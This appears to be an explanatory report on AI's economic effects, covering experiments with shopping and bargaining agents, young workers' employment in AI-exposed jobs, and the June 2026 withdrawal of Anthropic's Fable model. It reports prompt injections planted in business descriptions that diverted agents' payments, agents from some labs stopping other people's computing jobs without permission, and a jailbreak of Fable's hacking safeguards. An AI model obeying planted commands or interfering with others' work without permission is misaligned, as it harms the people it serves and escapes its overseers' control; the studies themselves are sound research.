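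The 2010 crash happened in a real market with billions of dollars at stake, so it shows that automated traders can cause a crash. But it happened once, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the fund group's program to see whether prices would have fallen anyway. Researchers can run a simulated market hundreds of times and change one thing, but they have to invent the customers, the goods and the rules. Their results suggest what AI agents might do with other people's money, but may not hold outside the simulation.

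### Agents that shop: Magentic Marketplace

The most elaborate of these simulations is Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which gave every customer and every business its own AI agent. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas from a place with live music and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched a directory, messaged businesses, received offers and paid for one. All the customers and businesses were invented.

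The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

benefit to the customer = (value × fit) − price

The fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. If the food normally costs $15, its value is $30, so an agent that meets every requirement for $14 earns its customer $16. An agent that buys the same food for $12 at a restaurant without the live music the customer wanted loses its customer $12. Most people would mind the missing music less than that, so the scores exaggerate small mistakes.

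When the agents received the three best-matching businesses to choose from, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Results were worse when the agents had to search for themselves, though most of the leading companies' models still did better than a shopper who knew every menu and price but nothing about amenities. Some smaller models did much worse, and one often finished without paying or bought from one business after another.

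When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by about 65% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

One reason may be that the agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose a contractor's first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of three equally good offers. But businesses would soon learn that answering quickly wins more customers than a better price, and would compete to respond first, as high-frequency traders do.

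The researchers also had some businesses cheat by inventing awards and reviews, spreading false rumours of food poisoning at competitors, or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to fool, and hidden commands often diverted all their payments to the cheating business.

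These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may be more patient. The agents also had no chance to learn from a bad purchase, whereas real customers would eventually leave a bad review or switch to another agent. All the agents in a given market used the same model, so we can't tell from the study what happens when one person's agent bargains against a better one.

### Bargaining with unequal agents: Project Deal

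Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each got $100 to spend. Their agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system for a week without consulting them.

The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The participants did not know about this difference or which of the four markets was real. In the real one, where everyone had Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

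People with the weaker agent did get worse deals:

- Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.
- For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average.
- Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers.

These differences are substantial, since the median item sold for $12. The average person in the real market made 2.7 purchases and 2.7 sales, so having Haiku as their agent would have cost them about $14 in worse prices, plus the deals they missed. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

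Anthropic also found that Opus agents sold items for an average of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents. The comparison of identical items suggests that having a Haiku buyer accounts for only about $2.45 of this $5.55 gap. The rest may well arise because the two kinds of pair traded different things. Anthropic acknowledges that even the estimates for identical items could be too high if Opus was better at finding people who wanted an item badly.

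There is little sign that people noticed. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Their preferences are weaker evidence, because only 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, which is well within what chance would produce. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest preference.

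The participants also saw their results from all four markets before answering, so the seller of the bike could compare $65 with $38. A real customer who used one agent in one market would see only the $38, and might be happy with the sale.

Nobody lost money to a better agent, because people only carried out the deals from a market in which everyone had Opus. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some told their agents to be nice. Businesses that profit from each sale would probably try harder. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change its results, so a person with a weaker model may not be able to compensate with better instructions.

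Nearly half of the participants said they would pay for such a service. But as with the translation agency, the total is a poor measure of who gained, because each extra dollar an Opus seller earned on a sale came from the buyer.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Separate agents can also do badly when they are equally capable and nobody is trying to win. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two arrangements for people who share something limited. In one, a single agent called the coordinator acts for everybody. In the other, each person has their own agent, and the agents can usually send each other messages. The study covers 77 invented scenarios of four kinds and up to five recent models. For two Claude models, three of the four kinds gave these results:

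| What people share | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show how much valuable work got done, as a share of the maximum possible. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up the slot was rebooked.

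The agents failed in different ways. In the computing-budget experiment, many did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models instead stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher.

In the fourth kind of scenario, agents filled a shared food order or booked a group trip, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met that request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived. The researchers then made the ordering system refuse to check out until the agent had read its messages, which,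 like the five-second pause in 2010, gave information time to arrive. When they reran the failed Opus 5 cases with this rule, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without it.

Adding an agent to direct the others also improved every team that shared a computing budget. At the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, along with two other rules, raised the success of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. The coordinator didn't get these instructions and might have improved with them too. Still, much of the clinic's problem seems to have been bad instructions, which are easier to fix than a flaw in having separate agents.

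The researchers wrote the scenarios with the help of language models. They also used Claude to judge whether an agent had permission to stop another's job, and did not check its verdicts against human judgments. They scored the main outcomes mechanically, so those figures are more reliable. They did not test teams that mixed stronger and weaker agents, so Project Deal is still the best evidence that a weaker agent costs its owner money.

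The comparison also gives the coordinator an advantage it may not have in real markets. The coordinator sees everyone's requests and has no reason to favour anyone. That suits colleagues with a shared budget, but a buyer and a seller could hardly trust one agent to act for both. A good result for the group can also be bad for people outside it. If one program set the rents for every landlord in a city, the landlords might score very well on a test like this while their tenants paid more.

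## Entry-level jobs: what payroll data show

Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while total employment has kept growing. The main evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll records first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. The study's critics accept that young workers in these jobs are struggling but doubt that AI is the main reason.

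### How automation changes the number of jobs

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Software that takes over some of them can reduce employment, because the same output needs fewer hours of human work. But it also makes the output cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, and it can create tasks that nobody did before.

Suppose a web-design agency sells 100 websites a year, each requiring 40 hours of work from a senior programmer and 60 from a junior one. After adopting an AI system that does 50 of the junior's 60 hours, the agency cuts its prices.

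| | Senior hours | Junior hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 100 websites | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| With AI, 100 websites | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| With AI, 200 websites | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| With AI, 300 websites | 12,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |

If lower prices double the agency's sales, it needs as many hours of human work as before, but the juniors' hours fall by two-thirds. Even if sales triple and total hours rise by half, the juniors have only half their original hours. New tasks, such as checking the AI's code, could add more hours. Juniors might get some of them, but seniors may be better at spotting mistakes.

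### How researchers measure exposure

AI exposure is the estimated share of an occupation's tasks that current AI can do or speed up. The Stanford study mainly uses a measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which starts from a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and as half if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and two count as half, has an exposure of (4 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

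The researchers rank more than 700 occupations by this score and divide them into fifths. Each fifth has about the same number of occupations, but the number of workers differs. In a closely related sample, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of workers and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, while home health aides are mostly in the two least exposed fifths.

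A high exposure score doesn't mean that employers use AI or need fewer people. The web-design agency's programmers would have the same score in every row of the table. The study therefore also uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which records what people ask Claude to do. The index separates automation, where the user hands over a whole task, from use where the user and the model work together. However, it covers only one company's models.

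### The payroll sample and its six findings

ADP, a payroll company, serves firms that employ over 26 million people in the United States. The study follows the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at any one time. About 30% of the records had no job title, so the researchers filled the gaps where they could from the same person's records in other months. The sample has a higher share of large firms and of workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. ADP helps fund the Stanford lab and may review the paper to protect confidential information.

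Brynjolfsson and colleagues report six facts:

1. There is no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%.
2. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
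3. The gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
4. Employers are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not losing more of those they already have. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.
5. The declines occur mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising.
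6. Employers have adjusted the number of workers much more than their base pay.

The fifth fact is the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the decline. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automation (a typical step up the scale), employment growth among 22–25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26–30 and close to zero for those over 40. Newer data on Claude's use show a similar result for automation but a less clear one for assistance.

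A possible reason is that young workers rely more on codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge gained through practice. The researchers had a language model score ADP's job descriptions for both kinds. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that depend heavily on codified knowledge, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees.

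The finding on pay is less informative than it looks. The payroll records cover base salary but not bonuses, commissions or shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut salaries in the short run, so hiring less may be the easier way to save money.

### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100,000 workers, the exposed group would now have 89,000 and the other 110,000. To keep pace, the exposed group would also have needed 110,000, so the ratio is

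0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

which leaves a gap of 19%. The number of young people in exposed jobs therefore fell by 11%, not 19%. The rest of the gap comes from growth in other jobs.

This also means that someone who switches from the exposed group to the comparison group widens the gap twice. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a home health aide, the exposed group has one fewer worker and the comparison group has one more. The researchers found that the rate of switching between exposure groups changed little over the period, so switching doesn't explain the gap. But they couldn't identify people who would have entered an exposed occupation and instead started in another. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones.

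Earlier versions of the study gave 13%, from data up to July 2025, and then 16%, from data up to September 2025. Those figures can't be compared directly with the 19% because they came from a different method, which compared workers within the same firm in the same month. That method largely removes the effect of firm-wide events, such as a bank freezing all hiring because interest rates have risen, which would affect both its programmers and its less exposed staff. The 19% comes from a simple comparison without that adjustment. The simple comparison gives 15% for July 2025, so the gap has grown from 15% to 19% in a year.

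The authors now prefer the simple figure because it needs no modelling choices, which is reasonable, but their original method now gives weaker results. After improving how they match job titles to exposure scores, they applied that method to the new data. The estimated decline for the most exposed fifth was less than half what they had first reported, and chance could easily account for it (p = 0.26). The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up. In their August 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they acknowledge that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

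### Timing and interest rates

The best-known criticism is *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer, but the arguments are easy to check. For software developers and customer service workers aged 22–25, almost half of the decline recorded in the 2025 version of the study had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT was then only seven months old, and OpenAI did not launch a version for large companies until that August. Few employers could have reorganised their work around AI so quickly.

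Iscenko and Curto Millet also looked at job advertisements. Openings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, which makes it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Information, finance and professional services are sensitive to borrowing costs, and they employed about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed.

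In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford team conceded part of the point about timing. When they compared workers within firms, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they thought other factors had caused at least some of the earlier fall. The 19% figure still covers the whole period since November 2022, so it includes that earlier fall.

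The evidence against interest rates as the explanation is stronger. By an independent measure of how strongly each occupation responds to rates, occupations exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and has little exposure to AI. For the youngest workers, adjusting for this measure only reduced the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. But the measure uses data from before 2020 and doesn't distinguish workers by age, so it may miss some of what happened to young office workers in 2022.

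### The pandemic and what came before ChatGPT

Between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. During the pandemic, office work could continue from home while many other jobs stopped. The most exposed occupations have since lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed, and some critics suspect that this decline is only the end of the pandemic boom.

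A temporary boom is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The first 13 points of the fall returned the exposed occupations to about their pre-pandemic position by late 2022. If the end of the boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years, by about another 17 points. This doesn't rule out other lasting changes that began around the same time.

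Remote work may be one cause of the decline in junior hiring, since beginners learn less from colleagues who are at home. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain the decline in jobs exposed to AI. When the Stanford team ran the same analysis on ADP's records, AI exposure remained the better predictor. The two teams used different samples and defined junior workers differently, one by role and the other by age, so it is hard to say which result would hold for the whole country.

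### Education

Differences in education weaken the study's case the most. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates, while many of the most exposed occupations require a degree. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In the sample that starts in 2021, it fell from 19 to 6, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

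This may mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates. The pandemic disrupted their schooling, for example, and employers may find them less well prepared. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, the damage should appear in jobs for graduates, and comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates would hide part of AI's effect.

Poor preparation among graduates can't explain why the same pattern appears in jobs that rarely require a degree. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. A similar gap appeared among workers up to age 30.

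### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet also pointed out that a freeze on all hiring will look like a problem for young people, even if employers treat every age the same. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and for a year nobody hires or dismisses anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22–25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 to 300. The group aged 26–30 gains 100 people and loses 100, so its size doesn't change.

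A general slowdown that was worse in exposed occupations could therefore produce much of what the Stanford team found, even if AI was not replacing beginners in particular. The critics' data on job advertisements support this, since openings for junior and senior staff in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which workers aged out of the youngest group had not changed much. They also found a similar gap among workers aged 18–21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. Part of the ageing effect arises because people start less exposed jobs earlier, often straight from school. Starting ages differ less in these two cases, yet the gap remains. A hiring freeze would also leave employment in the older groups level, but employment of 35–49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of jobs grew by about 10%. Some of that growth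 may come from people ageing into the group, but employers probably kept recruiting experienced staff while taking on fewer beginners.

If the critics are right, AI did not cause the slowdown in entry-level hiring, but the slowdown still harms young people. The cause matters for what happens next, because a slowdown caused by high interest rates should end when borrowing gets cheaper, while one caused by AI could get worse.

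AI has probably contributed to the decline since 2024. The link with automation, the age pattern and the continued widening are hard to explain without AI. But the 19% probably overstates AI's contribution, since it includes the decline before 2024 and is not adjusted for education or for slowdowns at particular firms.

### National surveys and the Yale results

The gap is much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a national household survey. Its data show that between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. In ADP's records, the gap over the same period is 13.2 points.

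The gap is similar in the two sources for the kind of work that people worry about most. In professional services, information and finance, it is 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's records. The sources differ sharply in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows the most exposed jobs growing much faster than the least exposed. Part of the difference comes from the Census Bureau's revised estimates of immigration, which changed how much weight it gives to different people's answers. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap roughly doubles, to 4.7 points, but is still far smaller than ADP's.

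Young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside ADP's sample, such as new businesses. The sample would then show fewer young workers at the firms it covers but miss those hired elsewhere. For this reason, the authors warn against applying the size of their result to the whole economy.

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI and employment using national surveys, has consistently found little or no effect on workers as a whole. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had also not clearly shifted in line with AI's arrival. These findings are consistent with the first of the Stanford team's six facts. They would contradict the second only if the Yale researchers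 had looked for a gap among young workers in exposed jobs and the survey had included enough of those workers to detect it.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is a more direct challenge. It examined unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for their first job. Their unemployment rate had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

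Both results could be right, because they measure different things. A computer science graduate who works in a shop is missing from the count of young programmers but is not unemployed. If many graduates are settling for jobs like that, the harm will appear in their earnings and careers but barely in the unemployment rate.

### A small total and a large loss

The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, and that the rate went down only because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

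Layoffs blamed on AI are also few compared with the size of the economy. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The bank also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend. That gain can't simply be subtracted from the layoffs, because the layoff figure counts announcements and the construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend. A laid-off customer service worker in Ohio is also unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana, and the construction work ends once the building is finished.

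The layoff count can be too low or too high. It includes only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it misses jobs that employers quietly stopped filling. But some companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, either to correct earlier over-hiring or to free up money for AI, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford policy institute SIEPR. Another count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, fell from a record 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI did not become far less capable in those months, so these figures must depend heavily on the plans of a few large companies and the reasons they choose to give.

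The payroll study's fourth fact explains why layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, they don't have to announce it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that found the same pattern on a larger scale. The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic would have predicted, mostly because employers had not hired people. The report's researchers caution that interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may also have contributed. A trend from 2005 to 2019 is also only a rough guide to what would have happened by 2026.

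A large loss for one group can be hard to see in total employment. People aged 22–25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of workers that age were in the two most exposed fifths, so young workers in exposed jobs made up about 4.2% of the total (0.074 × 0.57). If they are now short by 21 jobs for every 100 they had at the start, the shortfall is about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample (0.042 × 0.21). Total employment grew by 6% over the same period, so the loss would appear in the total as slightly slower growth at most. The effect on the unemployment rate would be even smaller, because many of the people affected found other work.

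Layoffs may not stay low. Goldman expects the current pattern of little hiring and little firing to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). The bank also forecasts that AI could displace one worker in 11, and notes that companies have tended to delay layoffs from automation until recessions (Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). If that pattern holds, a low layoff count during a period of growth is a poor guide to the next downturn.

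### Data that could identify the cause

The most useful data would show which employers adopted AI, when, and whom they hired before and after. Researchers can't get this from ADP's records because the firms are anonymous, so the Stanford team compared states instead. The decline for young people in the most exposed jobs was sharpest, at about 19%, in the states where people used Claude most. That is consistent with an effect of AI, but those states probably also have more technology companies, which had other reasons to cut hiring.

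Other researchers have compared firms, with conflicting results. In the United States, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers, but it was unrelated to whether their employer encouraged the use of AI. Such comparisons are difficult because firms choose whether to adopt AI. SIEPR cites a study in which firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, but growing firms may be better able to afford it.

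An experiment would avoid this problem. A company with 200 branches could give an AI system to 100 of them, chosen at random, and record how many beginners each branch hired over the next two years. Interest rates, the pandemic and the quality of graduates would affect both groups equally, so a lasting difference in hiring would be strong evidence that AI caused it. The experiment would not measure how hiring changes when customers move between companies or when AI creates new kinds of work elsewhere.

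The timing of new abilities could provide another test. AI could do some tasks by 2023 and others only by 2025 or 2026. If AI is responsible, hiring of beginners should fall in each occupation after AI becomes able to do that occupation's tasks, whereas a rise in interest rates would affect all occupations at about the same time. To run this test, researchers would need exposure scores updated as models improve, and monthly records of every worker's age and occupation, which no US agency publishes.

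### Who bears the loss

If the pattern continues, people who have just finished their education and trained for an exposed occupation will lose most. A shared screening system can also reject them at every employer that uses it. Women will probably make up more than half of this group. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, about 65% of young women in the payroll sample work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, compared with about half of young men. Within those occupations, exposure affects both sexes similarly, so the imbalance comes mainly from the jobs they hold.

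Older workers are safer while they keep their jobs. But Goldman found that among people laid off in cuts linked to AI, those aged 35 and over suffered the most, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026).

Employers may eventually lose too. Experienced programmers start as juniors, so a company that stops hiring juniors will have nobody to promote in ten years. But training a beginner is expensive, and a competitor can hire that person away once they are trained. Each company therefore has a reason to spend part of the training money on AI, save the rest, and hope that others will do the training, even if all of them would be better off with a steady supply of experienced staff.

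It would be hard to compensate the young people who miss out. Australia could repay the victims of Robodebt because it had a record of every debt, but there is no list of people who would have been hired if AI had not taken over some of a job's tasks. In the United States, someone who has never worked usually can't claim unemployment benefit either. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, wants governments to spend some of the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services. That would help people without requiring them to prove why they lost out, though a job in a care home would not give an aspiring programmer the experience that software employers want.

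## Dependence on a few AI suppliers: the June 2026 model withdrawal

Employers who give beginners' work to AI come to depend on the company that supplies the AI, and only a handful of companies make the most capable models. On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone.

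No US law requires a licence to release an AI model, and an executive order of 2 June expressly denied any plan to require one. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the government now runs a licensing system anyway. In August it completed a "voluntary framework" for testing advanced models but did not publish it. Conner pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with other governments. The June withdrawal is the strongest evidence for Conner's view, because it showed AI companies what could happen if they refused a government request.

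### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Fable is the version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards that block most help with hacking. Two days later Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic and rents it computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it and provided no details of the threat.

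The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The programmer Willison (2026) had set up a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Fable replied to the 36th greeting, but the 37th, at 9:59 p.m., returned an error message.

According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the order probably took the form of an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is unclear whether it had the legal authority to do so. When someone in Paris sends Fable a question, they receive an answer, but the model stays on a server. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives had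 passed a bill to extend the law to it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also treats the question as unsettled.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as a request to read some code and repair its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Anthropic's account has more outside support, but the government never disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders cannot properly weigh its evidence.

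The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Mythos remained available only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company to face such controls can learn little from them.

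On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order, and the government cleared a broad launch about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### What customers lost

There seems to be no public count of the businesses affected, and no estimate of what the nineteen days cost them. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been available for only three days, so that figure probably means everyone who could have used it.

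A programmer who blogs as theahura (2026) recalls in *Tech Things* working on a computer game that evening with an AI agent, which suddenly reported that its model no longer existed. The programmer tried connecting to Anthropic another way, then searched for a bug in the team's own software until a friend explained that the government had banned Fable. A business with hundreds of automated processes could waste far more time searching its own systems for a nonexistent bug.

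Switching was easy for many users because the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models. Willison got an error message recommending Opus 4.8, the next model down, and a simple program needed only a new model name. Opus was also cheaper, at $25 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) compared with $50 for Fable. A company that generated 10 million tokens a day would have paid $250 a day instead of $500. It would have lost money overall only if Fable's better work was worth more than the extra $250 a day, which may not have been true for routine tasks.

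The Pentagon's experience suggests that leaving a supplier altogether takes much longer. In March it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic is fighting in court. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). If so, up to a third of the work could have remained after three months, even for an organisation with ample resources and a strong wish to leave. The figure is unlikely to understate progress, because the Pentagon published it during a feud with Anthropic.

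The estimate of the damage to Anthropic itself is better, although it is only one forecaster's opinion. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2027 unchanged at about $93 billion, partly because Anthropic's popular coding product ran on other models. It cut the chance of a stock-market listing by that month from 88% to 78%. Anthropic listed on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecast's central date.

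The June withdrawal was a mild test of dependence. Few customers can have built much on a three-day-old model, and an older one from the same company was ready to replace it. An order covering every Anthropic model would have sent the company's customers to competitors all at once on a Friday night.

### Market share and the concentration index

People who worry about "concentration" in AI can mean that a few firms make most of the sales, that customers can't leave them, or that their owners gain too much income and influence. These don't always go together. A small firm whose customers can't leave may have more power over them than a firm with most of the sales has over customers who can switch in an afternoon.

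Economists often measure concentration of sales with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight, so the leader here, with 40% of sales, contributes more than half of the total score.

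In their 2023 merger guidelines, US authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and presume that a merger there harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, their combined 30% share would contribute 900 instead of 500, raising the index by 400 to 3,400. These thresholds apply only to mergers, so a firm doesn't break any rule by winning 40% of the market with a better product.

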